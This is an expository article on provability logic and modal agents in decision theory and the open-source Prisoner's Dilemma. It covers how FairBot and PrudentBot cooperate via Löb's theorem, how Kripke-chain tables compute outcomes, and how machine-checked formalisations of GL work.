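To find out what a decision theory does on a decision problem, one puts the formulas of the problem into the slots of the theory. Every uⱼ was inside a box, so every aᵢ in the result is inside a box too, even if it was outside all boxes in the decision problem. A version of the fixed point theorem for several formulas then applies. One solves the first condition for a₁ in terms of the other variables, puts the solution into the remaining conditions, and continues until no variables are left. The result is a list of closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ such that, for each i,

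GL ⊢ Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P₁(A₁, …, Aₘ), …, Pₙ(A₁, …, Aₘ)).

Any other list with this property is provably equivalent to it, so the outcomes Uⱼ = Pⱼ(A₁, …, Aₘ) are also unique up to provable equivalence. Every modal decision theory therefore takes exactly one action and gets exactly one outcome on every modal decision problem with the right number of actions and outcomes.

Fallenstein's tutorial also gives a mechanical way of turning an agent's code into formulas when the code is more complicated than in the first example. It works for programs that ask the oracle a finite list of questions of the form "does PA prove this?". One goes through every possible pattern of yes and no answers and works out from the code which action the program would return. The formula for action i is then the disjunction of all the patterns that lead to action i, with □φ for each yes and ¬□φ for each no. The agent in the first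 example has two questions and so four patterns, and it returns 1 in two of them:

(□(a₁ → u₁) ∧ □(a₂ → u₁)) ∨ (□(a₁ → u₁) ∧ ¬□(a₂ → u₁)).

This simplifies to □(a₁ → u₁), as before. With m actions and n outcomes, an agent that checks every action-outcome pair, as modal UDT does, has mn questions and 2^(mn) possible patterns of answers. Three actions and three outcomes already give 512 patterns, although much shorter formulas are usually available.

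The same format can handle chance. Abram Demski pointed out in another comment on Slepnev's post that the outcomes can be statements about the agent's expected utility. This assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, and it is unrealistic in complicated situations, where exact expected values are often intractable.

The environment may also be another agent. If X and Y play the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's source code, each is the other's environment, but neither can run the other. Both formulas therefore have to be fully modalized. FairBot's, for example, is

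[FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C],

where [FB(X) = C] means that FairBot cooperates with X. This has the same form as a ↔ □u, with the opponent's cooperation as the good outcome. Barasz and colleagues define a whole class of such players, which they call modal agents. A modal agent's formula may refer to what the opponent does against it, and also to what the opponent does against a fixed set of simpler modal agents.

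### Slepnev's four cases and "logical causality"

The post by Slepnev begins with the smallest possible version of such an agent. It has one sentence A for the action and one sentence O for the outcome that the agent wants, connected by

A ↔ □(A → O).

The agent acts if and only if PA proves that its acting implies O. Slepnev works out what happens for four choices of O. In each case, by de Jongh's rule, A is equivalent to □O with every A in O replaced by ⊤.

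| O | A is equivalent to | Does the agent act? | Is O true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ⊥ | □⊥ | no | no |
| A | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ¬A | □⊥ | no | yes |

The second and fourth cases have the same solution because A → ⊥ and A → ¬A are both equivalent to ¬A, so both conditions reduce to A ↔ □¬A. The solution, □⊥, is false, so the agent does not act. When O is ¬A, the agent achieves its goal by not acting, but PA cannot prove that it does, because O is then equivalent to the consistency of PA.

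The agent gets O in every case except the one where O is false by stipulation. Slepnev describes this as a kind of causality for a setting that has none in the ordinary sense. A and O are sentences about natural numbers with fixed truth values, so it makes no more sense to say that one causes the other than to say that 1 + 1 = 2 causes 2 + 2 = 4. The agent can still use a provable implication from A to O the way people use their knowledge of causes and effects, choosing an action because of what follows from it. The proposal gives one precise sense to the question Dai left open, of how the world depends on the output of a program that is part of it.

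As Demski noted in the comments, an advantage of this approach is that nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the environment. If the environment contains another program that PA can prove equivalent to the agent's, any implication from "the agent takes this action" also accounts for that program. This follows from ordinary logic, whereas the updateless proposal had to require it separately.

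Provable implication is much weaker than causation. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so an action that the agent does not take implies every outcome. This does no harm in the four cases, but it causes many difficulties for agents with more options.

Demski also objected to the name "logical causality" because it suggests an account of arbitrary mathematical counterfactuals, such as what would be true if π were 3. Slepnev's model covers only counterfactuals about the agent's own actions and does not extend to the other kind in any obvious way. A theory that refutes "π = 3" also proves that "π = 3" implies every statement, so these implications do not distinguish sensible consequences from absurd ones. *Operationalizing FDT*, a later post on functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, still asks how to construct a graph showing which logical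 facts cause which others. It proposes defining the arrows by conditional independence, as statisticians do for ordinary causal graphs, rather than by provability.

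## Computing what the agents do

The condition that describes an agent has only one solution, but what the agent does is rarely obvious from the condition. One can find out by filling in a table. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum tutorial on matches between such agents, compares the method to using truth tables in ordinary propositional logic. Unlike the rows of a truth table, each row here depends on the ones before it.

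### The chain of levels

The rows are possible worlds, arranged in a chain and numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A world's number is its level, and each world sees all the worlds at lower levels and no others. The connectives work within a level as they do in propositional logic. The rule for the box is:

□φ is true at level n if and only if φ is true at every level below n.

There are no levels below 0, so every boxed formula is true at level 0, even □⊥. At level 1 and every higher level, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at level 0. The formula □□⊥ is true at levels 0 and 1 and false from level 2 on. In general, □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, is true at levels 0 to n−1 and false at all the others.

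Since □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ expresses the inconsistency of PA+n, level n is a world where PA+n is inconsistent but every weaker theory in the sequence is consistent. All these theories are in fact consistent, so no level matches the actual natural numbers.

A single chain is enough to evaluate closed formulas (those without variables), even though models of GL can branch. Take any world in a finite model, and let n be the number of steps in the longest path that starts from it. Because accessibility is transitive, this world sees at least one world with each smaller number, and none with the number n or higher. So if a closed formula has the same value at every world as at the chain level with that world's number, the formula with a box in front does too. By induction from ⊥, this holds for every closed formula. GL therefore proves a closed formula exactly when it is true at every level of the chain.

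The argument fails if there are variables, since two worlds with the same number can give p different values. For example,

□(⊡p → q) ∨ □(⊡q → p)

is true at every level of the chain whatever the values of p and q, but GL does not prove it. It is false at a world that sees just two others, neither of which sees the other, if only p is true at one and only q at the other. Adding all formulas of this form to GL gives a stronger logic called GL.3. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, give a computer-checked proof that GL.3 has no closed theorems that GL lacks. They also show that GL.3 contains exactly the principles that PA proves when the variables stand for sentences built from □⊥ with connectives and boxes. Every statement about what one modal agent does against another is equivalent to a sentence of this kind, so modal agents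 obey some general laws that arbitrary sentences do not.

### Three tables

One can fill in a fully modalized condition level by level, from 0 upwards, without solving it first. The Gödel sentence, p ↔ ¬□p, gives this table:

| Level | □p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |
| 3 | false | true |

Every boxed formula is true at level 0, so □p is true there and p is false. This makes □p false at every later level, so p is true at all of them.

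The contrary agent, which takes action 1 unless it finds a proof that it will get 10, has the same table. Its environment runs the agent, so u ↔ a, where a is not inside a box. We can still compute the table, because at each level we find the agent's action first and then use it to find the outcome.

Henkin's sentence, p ↔ □p, is simpler:

| Level | □p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | true | true |
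| 2 | true | true |

Here p is true at level 0, and at every later level it is true because it was true at all the levels below.

With two agents, there are two conditions to solve together. Suppose the first agent is FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and the second cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects. If a means that the first agent cooperates and b means that the second does, the conditions are a ↔ □b and b ↔ □¬a.

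| Level | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | true | false |
| 2 | false | false |
| 3 | false | false |

At level 1, a is true because b was true at level 0, and b is false because ¬a was false at level 0. At level 2, a becomes false because b was false at level 1. Both a and b stay false at every later level, so both agents defect.

The forum tutorial suggests thinking of the worlds as levels of quotation: reality, then an agent imagining its opponent, then the agent imagining its opponent imagining it, and so on. This helps explain why the circularity is not a problem here, although it can make programs that simulate each other run forever. The truth of a boxed statement depends only on lower levels, and there are none below level 0, so the evaluation ends.

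### When to stop

The tables are infinite, but one can always tell when to stop. A boxed formula can change its value only once, from true to false. It becomes false one level after the formula inside it first fails, and it stays false because that failure is below every later level.

Suppose that no boxed formula in the conditions changes between one level and the next. The boxed formulas determine the variables, so the variables don't change either, and neither do the formulas inside the boxes. Nothing can then change at any later level. All the changes therefore happen in consecutive steps from the start. If the conditions contain k different boxed formulas, there are at most k such steps, and every value is final by level k.

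Arbital applies this bound to the Gödel sentence, which has one box and so settles by level 1. The pair of agents has two boxed formulas, □b and □¬a, and settles at level 2.

### Reading off the formula

The finished table also yields the closed formula that solves each condition. The formula

□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥

is true at level n and nowhere else. If a variable's final value is false, it is true at only finitely many levels, and the solution is the disjunction of these formulas for the levels where it is true. If the final value is true, one takes the disjunction for the levels where it is false and negates it.

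The Gödel sentence is false only at level 0, where the formula above simplifies to □⊥, so the solution is ¬□⊥. Henkin's sentence is never false, so its solution is ⊤. In the match between the two agents, b is true only at level 0, so it is equivalent to □⊥. The variable a is true at levels 0 and 1, and the disjunction of the formulas for these levels simplifies to □□⊥.

Some solutions are longer. The condition p ↔ (¬□p ∧ □□⊥) makes p false at level 0, true at level 1 and false from level 2 on, so its solution is □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥.

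### Why the final value is the true one

What an agent does depends on whether a sentence is true of the natural numbers, and no single level represents them. The final value nevertheless gives the right answer. To see why, first consider which closed formulas PA proves. If ψ is true at every level, GL proves it, and therefore so does PA. Suppose instead that ψ is false at level n. Then GL proves

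ψ → (□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥),

because the part in parentheses is false only at level n, where ψ is false too. If PA proved ψ, it would also prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would prove □ⁿ⊥. But □ⁿ⊥ is false, and PA proves nothing false. So PA proves a closed formula exactly when it is true at every level.

So □ψ is true of the natural numbers exactly when ψ is true at every level, which is also when the final value of □ψ is true. Every closed formula is a combination of ⊥ and boxed formulas, and the connectives work the same way in arithmetic as at a level. The final value of any closed formula is therefore its truth value in the natural numbers.

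This depends on PA being sound. Let T be PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and let □ stand for provability in T. T is consistent, since PA cannot refute the axiom, but T proves □⊥. A classification of theories that Saitou and Noguchi formalise implies that the true closed formulas about T are those that hold at level 1. If the two agents in the last table search for proofs in T, the first cooperates and the second defects. T proves that every statement is provable in T, including the statement that the first agent defects, so T proves that the second agent cooperates. The first agent finds this proof and cooperates. FairBot is therefore exploitable if the theory it uses is unsound.

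### Which theory can prove what an agent does

The axioms of PA+n are together equivalent, given PA, to ¬□ⁿ⊥, which is true from level n on. PA+n therefore proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at level n and every higher level. Since a closed formula with k boxes keeps the same truth value from level k on, PA+k either proves or refutes it. In the match above, PA+1 proves that the second agent defects, but proving that the first agent defects requires PA+2.

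Not all agents are this tractable. Barasz and colleagues point out that it is easy to write agents whose actions no PA+n can settle. For example, an agent might cooperate if and only if the combined axioms of every PA+n are consistent. No closed formula of GL is equivalent to that condition.

An agent may also search for proofs in one of the stronger theories. "PA+m proves φ" translates as □(¬□ᵐ⊥ → φ), which is true at level n if φ is true at every level from m to n−1. Using PA+m therefore means ignoring the lowest m levels of the table. FairBot's match with DefectBot shows the effect. DefectBot never cooperates, so FairBot's cooperation, c, is equivalent to □⊥.

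| Level | c | PA proves ¬c | PA+1 proves ¬c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | true |

FairBot defects because the final value of c is false. Level 0 is the only level where c is true, and PA+1 excludes that level, so PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects while PA cannot.

### The cost

A table for conditions with k boxed formulas needs k + 1 rows. To fill in a row, a program only has to store, for each boxed formula, whether the formula inside was true in every earlier row. Each row takes a number of steps roughly proportional to m, the total length of the conditions. Since k is smaller than m, the whole table takes at most about m² steps.

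The conditions can be very long if one writes out every pattern of answers that an agent's proof searches might give. A program can avoid this by running the agent's code directly at each level and using the lower levels to answer the agent's questions about provability. For an agent that checks every combination of three actions and three outcomes, the program needs nine answers at each level instead of a formula built from 512 patterns.

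The table needs extra columns when a modal agent consults simpler agents. To find out what X does against Y, one may also need to know what Y does against each simpler agent in X's formula, what those agents do against Y, and so on. This process ends because, by definition, a modal agent can refer only to agents simpler than itself. If X and the agents it relies on total r, and Y and the agents it relies on total s, there are at most rs pairings. Each pairing has two moves to work out, so a single table with at most 2rs columns can hold them all.

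Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is much harder. If the formula contains variables, a counterexample may need a branching model in which the variables take different values on different branches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure that searches depth-first through trees of limited depth, but the number of possibilities can grow exponentially. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and no problem in PSPACE is harder. A polynomial-time method for it would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE, which many complexity theorists believe is impossible. Evaluating a match between particular agents avoids this difficulty because no free variables are left.

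### Programs that do the calculation

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that takes two modal agents and computes whether each cooperates with the other. Barasz and colleagues used it to check the results in their paper, in addition to proving them by hand.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later extended the program to modal UDT, so that it could also compute what an agent does in a decision problem. Their Haskell function takes three inputs: the number ℓ of the theory PA+ℓ in which to look for proofs, the environment, and a default action. An outer loop goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and an inner loop goes through the actions. For each pair, the code checks whether PA+ℓ proves that taking the action implies the outcome. It returns the first action that passes, or the default if none does. The definition is only a few lines long, so variants are easy to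 try.

Fallenstein warned that they had written the code quickly and could not guarantee that it was correct. But it helped the two researchers find a mistake of their own. For a version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that uses proofs, the code's answer contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked the proof they found an error.

### Machine-checked provability logic

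Other researchers have used proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, to verify the logic behind these calculations. In *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022), Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi formalised the proof that GL is complete for its possible-worlds models, and built a decision procedure for GL inside the proof assistant HOL Light. This work grew into a library, and *A Modular Proof of Semantic Completeness for Normal Systems* (Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2025) describes a version that covers seven modal logics, including GL. Its automated rule determines whether a formula is a theorem of the chosen logic, and constructs a countermodel if it is not.

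These projects treat GL as a modal logic and do not connect it to arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi formalised that connection as well, using the proof assistant Lean 4. Their development includes Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem, the fixed point theorem and Solovay's theorem relating GL to PA. They know of no earlier formalisation of Solovay's theorem. They also formalised his second theorem, which characterises the modal formulas that are true of the natural numbers under every realisation, whether or not PA proves them.

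The Lean development is less convenient for calculation than the HOL Light tools. It can compute a fixed point only from a formal derivation that the user enters by hand, and its search procedure for GL cannot run as an automatic proof step. The Lean developers note that formalisation has also corrected the literature on GL. A team using another proof assistant, Rocq, found and repaired an error in a published proof about the logic.

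## Designing agents that cooperate by proving facts about each other

The two simplest programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma ignore the opponent's source code. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, so their formulas are ⊤ and ⊥. Any opponent that defects exploits CooperateBot. DefectBot is unexploitable, but an opponent that is also unexploitable will defect against it, and both get 1 instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating. An agent that reads its opponent's source code can be as safe as DefectBot and still cooperate with many independently written programs.

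### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects:

[FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C].

In 2010, Slepnev published a version of the algorithm on LessWrong that searches only for proofs shorter than some large fixed length. Patrick LaVictoire recounts this history in a post announcing the paper on modal agents that he and five others wrote after a MIRI workshop in April 2013.

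FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and PA proves nothing false. But FairBot may defect against an opponent that cooperates, because PA cannot always prove that the opponent will. For example, Arbital's *Modal combat* includes an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Let f mean that FairBot cooperates with this agent, and q that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then f ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□f.

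| Level | f | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | false | true |
| 3 | false | true |

The agent cooperates and FairBot defects. PA cannot prove q because q is false at levels 0 and 1. FairBot gets a payoff of 3, although it is not designed to exploit other agents.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

When FairBot meets FairBot, the outcome is hard to guess, because both could follow their instructions by cooperating, if there are proofs that they cooperate, or by defecting, if there are no such proofs. Slepnev showed in an unpublished 2012 draft that they cooperate. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) gives two versions of the proof.

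The short proof is for two copies of the same program. Let A be the sentence [FB(FB) = C]. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A.

This version makes it seem that FairBot, like CliqueBot, cooperates with itself because the two programs are identical. The longer version doesn't assume that the programs are identical. For two FairBots written by different people, A means that the first cooperates with the second, and B means that the second cooperates with the first.

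1. By the definitions of the two programs, PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B.
2. Hence PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of a conjunction yields a proof of each part, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

Neither program runs the other, so there is no infinite regress. Each FairBot instead searches for a proof that the other cooperates, and will find one. The proof is a finite text that starts from the source code of the two programs. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since built an automated pipeline that writes such proofs for pairs of programs and checks them in Lean 4.

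The five steps yield mutual cooperation because each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates. The same use of Löb's theorem yields mutual defection if each agent instead defects exactly when PA proves that the other defects. With A and B now standing for the agents' defections, every step goes through as before.

A FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects only if it finds none. To prove that a FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that some sentence is not provable in PA, and so prove its own consistency. As LaVictoire explains, a proof that one FairBot cooperates leads to a proof that the other does, but a formal system cannot rule out that it will produce a contradiction. This is why PA can prove mutual cooperation but not mutual defection.

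There is also a way to get such cooperation without Löb's theorem. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, lets x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates" and explains a lemma due to James Payor:

if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The condition holds if each member of the group cooperates when it finds a proof of □x → x, the statement that everyone will cooperate if it is provable that they will. The lemma has a short proof. Since x implies □x → x, the sentence □x implies □(□x → x), which implies x by the condition. So □x → x is a theorem, and therefore so is □(□x → x). By the condition, x is then a theorem too. The argument works for groups of any size, uses only the first two of Löb's three properties of provability, and needs no specially constructed self-referential sentence.

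### Which differences cooperation survives

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different Gödel numberings, as long as PA can verify the definition of each. They can also cooperate when they search for proofs in different theories. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that the proof needs only some common theory, such as PA, in which steps 1 to 5 hold and whose theorems are all provable in both programs' theories. The two theories may even contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1, which has the axiom that PA is consistent, cooperates with one that uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. However, other agents can exploit the second FairBot because its theory is unsound.

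FairBot also cooperates with a program that does not look for proofs. Oesterheld shows that FairBot forms a cooperative equilibrium with the ε-grounded Fair Bot, which usually simulates its opponent and copies the result, and otherwise cooperates at once. If PA proves that this simulator is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and the simulator is then certain to cooperate whether or not it runs the simulation. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the simulator is certain to cooperate, and both programs cooperate.

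In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport gave an earlier argument for cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, which Douglas Hofstadter later called superrationality. The argument is that two rational players in the same position will make the same move, just as two good students who do the same sum will get the same answer, so each should choose as if choosing for both. This requires the players to be alike, whereas FairBot can cooperate with a very different program because it relies only on a proof about what its opponent does.

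Mutual cooperation between FairBots is also stable. Suppose one player submits FairBot and the other can submit any program. If FairBot cooperates, the other program also cooperates and gets 2. If FairBot defects, the other program gets at most 1. No program gets more than 2 against FairBot, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium. The same argument applies to any two unexploitable agents that cooperate with each other.

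### The case for defecting against CooperateBot

Against CooperateBot, FairBot's condition becomes □⊤, which is true, so FairBot cooperates and gets 2. It could have gotten 3 by defecting, at no risk. This could be seen as a virtue, since FairBot reciprocates the cooperation of an opponent that cooperates with everyone.

LaVictoire and colleagues reply that this way of thinking treats CooperateBot too much like a person. Someone with a cold, for example, might be deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put them in hospital, with a small chance of a serious outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. This can be written as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus "cooperates" by staying mild and the patient "cooperates" by going out and spreading it. Nobody thinks the patient owes it to the virus to infect friends. More generally, LaVictoire argues that any natural process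 that does not predict an agent's actions, such as a rock that might or might not fall on it, plays the part of a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and that the agent should not make concessions to such a process when it happens to do no harm.

The argument assumes that the payoffs include everything the player cares about. If the player prefers that both sides do well, even though the other side cannot respond to what the player does, then the payoffs are different and the game may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. A virus that could predict its host's behaviour, and mutated or didn't depending on that prediction, would be a different kind of opponent, and it might well make sense to negotiate with it.

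### PrudentBot

A better agent would defect against CooperateBot while keeping FairBot's good qualities. Such an agent was hard to find. LaVictoire had earlier devised one called Masquerade that came close, but it cooperated only with some more complicated variants of FairBot, not with FairBot itself. He and his coauthors found nothing better until they had a program that computed the results of matches.

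The agent they then found is PrudentBot. It cooperates with an opponent X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second check distinguishes opponents that cooperate only under some condition from those that cooperate regardless. With PA+1 written in terms of PA, the formula is

[PB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D]).

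PrudentBot's first check is the same as FairBot's, so it is unexploitable for the same reason. The table shows PrudentBot's move at each level against four opponents.

| Level | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | D | C | C |
| 2 | D | D | C | C |
| 3 | D | D | C | C |

The last row gives the actual moves. PrudentBot scores 3 against CooperateBot, 1 against DefectBot, and 2 against FairBot and its own copy, because both return its cooperation.

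DefectBot always defects, including against itself, so PrudentBot's second check succeeds at every level when its opponent is DefectBot. The outcome then depends only on the first check, which is the same as FairBot's, so PrudentBot, like FairBot, cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥ holds.

CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's first check at every level. It passes the second only if PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects, which would require PA+1 to be inconsistent. That condition, □□⊥, is true only at levels 0 and 1, so proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2.

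PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so FairBot passes the second check at every level. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot if PA proves that FairBot cooperates back, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. These are the same conditions as for two differently written FairBots, so both agents cooperate.

When PrudentBot plays against itself, its second check is whether PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. This check succeeds because, as the table shows, PrudentBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 on. Its condition for cooperating then reduces to p ↔ □p, which is Henkin's sentence, so both copies cooperate.

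PrudentBot and FairBot are both unexploitable and cooperate with each other, so it is an equilibrium for one player to submit PrudentBot and the other to submit FairBot. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes that this pair is also a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that the two players could not both gain by switching programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation.

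### Why the second check uses a stronger theory

It might seem simpler to use PA for both checks. Call the resulting agent V. Its condition is

[V(X) = C] ↔ □[X(V) = C] ∧ □[X(DB) = D].

V's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥, like PrudentBot's. In the table below, the second column gives V's move against DefectBot. The third shows whether V passes its own second check, which requires defection in every earlier row of the second column.

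| Level | V against DefectBot | V passes the second check | V against V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | C |
| 1 | D | false | D |
| 2 | D | false | D |

V defects against itself. It really does defect against DefectBot, but proving this takes PA+1, and V's second check uses only PA.

V does just as badly against every other agent of this kind. At level 0, where all boxed formulas are true, an agent whose formula keeps every variable inside a box makes the same move against every opponent. To pass V's two checks, an opponent would have to cooperate with V and defect against DefectBot at level 0, which no such agent can do. V can cooperate only with programs that are not of this kind, such as one that recognises V by its text. Using PA+1 avoids this problem because its proofs do not have to account for level 0.

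PA+1 is the weakest theory in the sequence that works, but it is not the best choice. PrudentBot defects against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. This FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □□⊥ holds, and PA+1 cannot refute □□⊥ because doing so would prove its own consistency. Both agents therefore defect, although each would have cooperated if it had found the right proof. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that using a much stronger theory in the second check lets the agent cooperate with more partners without making it less safe.

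Suppose a PrudentBot uses PA+m for the first check and PA+n for the second. Two PrudentBots, each with its own m and n, cooperate exactly when each one's n is greater than the other's m. This is because a PrudentBot's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to ⊥ with m + 1 boxes in front, which only PA+(m+1) or a stronger theory refutes.

| First PrudentBot (m, n) | Second PrudentBot (m, n) | Result |
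|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 100 | both cooperate |
| 0, 1 | 1, 2 | both defect |
| 0, 100 | 99, 1000 | both cooperate |

A programmer who wants many partners should thus keep m at 0, so that others can easily verify the agent's behaviour against DefectBot, and make n large. No n works for every partner, because PrudentBot with a given n still defects against a FairBot that uses PA+n. The programmer could use set theory for the second check, since the standard axioms of set theory prove that every PA+n is consistent. But the agent would then be outside the modal framework, which can express provability only in PA and the theories PA+n.

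### Modal agents and their rank

PrudentBot's formula mentions two matches, X against PrudentBot and X against DefectBot. The general definition allows any finite number of them.

An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank less than k and a fully modalized formula φ such that, for every agent Z,

PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

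The formula of a rank 0 agent can depend only on what the opponent does against that agent. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula also depends on what the opponent does against DefectBot, which is its Y₁. The condition on rank prevents circular definitions, in which X's formula depends on how the opponent treats Y while Y's depends on how the opponent treats X. Bertrand Russell's theory of types blocks circular definitions of sets in a similar way.

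The definition does not mention proofs about X's own move or about the simpler agents' moves against Z, but allowing them would not make any new agents definable. We can replace a simpler agent's move against Z with that agent's own formula, which refers only to Z's moves. X's own move remains on the right-hand side only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem eliminates it.

As a result, many different rules are equivalent to FairBot. Let a be the agent's cooperation and b the opponent's, and suppose the agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that both make the same move, so a ↔ □(a ↔ b). De Jongh's rule lets us replace a with ⊤ inside the box, which leaves FairBot's condition, a ↔ □b. The same replacement turns Payor's condition for two players, a ↔ □(□(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b)), into a ↔ □(□b → b), which is equivalent to a ↔ □b by Löb's axiom.

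Two modal agents always have a definite result against each other. Let x mean that X cooperates with Y, and y that Y cooperates with X. Then

x ↔ φ_X(y, …) and y ↔ φ_Y(x, …),

where the dots stand for matches in which one of the players is a simpler agent. Working upwards from the lowest ranks, we can assume that those matches already have closed formulas as their results. Substituting the second condition into the first gives

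x ↔ φ_X(φ_Y(x, …), …).

Every x on the right is inside a box, so the condition has exactly one solution up to provable equivalence. The two agents' formulas, together with those of the simpler agents they consult, therefore determine the outcome of the match.

### Behaviour instead of wording

A modal agent's behaviour does not depend on its own wording or that of its opponents. Call two agents Y and Z behaviourally equivalent if, for every agent W, PA proves that Y cooperates with W exactly when Z does. PA then proves that any modal agent X cooperates with Y exactly when it cooperates with Z. This is because X's move against Y depends on Y's moves against X and certain simpler agents, and its move against Z depends in the same way on Z's moves against those agents. PA proves that these moves agree, and sentences that PA proves equivalent can replace each other even inside boxes.

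CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats some behaviourally equivalent opponents differently, which no modal agent can do. Suppose we add a redundant clause to CliqueBot's formula but leave unchanged the text with which it compares its opponent. The new agent makes the same move as CliqueBot against every opponent, so the two are behaviourally equivalent. But CliqueBot cooperates with its exact copy and defects against the new agent.

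### What an agent of rank 0 cannot do

PrudentBot bases its choice partly on how its opponent would act against a third agent. It needs this kind of information to tell FairBot from CooperateBot, because any agent of rank 0, which considers only what its opponent does against it, also cooperates with CooperateBot if it achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot.

To see why, let X be an agent of rank 0 with formula φ. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so mutual cooperation requires

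PA ⊢ [X(FB) = C].

The formula φ has only one input, the opponent's move against X. For CooperateBot this input is ⊤, so X cooperates with CooperateBot exactly when φ(⊤) is true. For FairBot the input is □[X(FB) = C]. Since PA proves [X(FB) = C], it also proves □[X(FB) = C], so this input is provably equivalent to ⊤. PA therefore proves that X cooperates with FairBot exactly when φ(⊤) is true, and hence exactly when X cooperates with CooperateBot. Since PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

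Once PA proves that FairBot will cooperate with an agent X of rank 0, X cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. The two differ only in how they treat other players, which X cannot take into account. PrudentBot does distinguish them, so no formula of rank 0 can describe PrudentBot.

The theorem does not stop an agent of rank 0 from defecting against CooperateBot and cooperating with itself. The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an agent that refers only to the match it is playing and uses a weak theory and a strong one. It defects if the weak theory proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperates if only the strong theory proves it, and defects if neither does. With PA and PA+1 as the two theories, and z for the opponent's cooperation, the agent cooperates when

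¬□z ∧ □(¬□⊥ → z).

The agent defects against CooperateBot because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. When the agent meets its own copy, z is the agent's own move, which is defection at level 0, where □z is true, and cooperation at every later level. PA+1 can therefore prove that the copy cooperates but PA cannot, so the two cooperate. The agent is unexploitable because it cooperates only when PA+1 proves that its opponent does. When it plays FairBot, however, both defect, as the theorem requires. The author claims cooperation with only some FairBots, and the ordinary FairBot is not one of them for this pair of theories.

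How much variety is there among agents of rank 0? Another forum post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, asks whether every such agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself is FairBot under another description. A commenter, who worked on the question with Anthropic's AI model Claude, found that the answer is yes if the formula has no boxes inside other boxes. Writing Q for the opponent's cooperation, every unexploitable agent of this simple form is equivalent to one of four:

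| Formula | Against itself |
|---|---|
| ⊥ | defects |
| □⊥ | defects |
| □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ | defects |
| □Q (FairBot) | cooperates |

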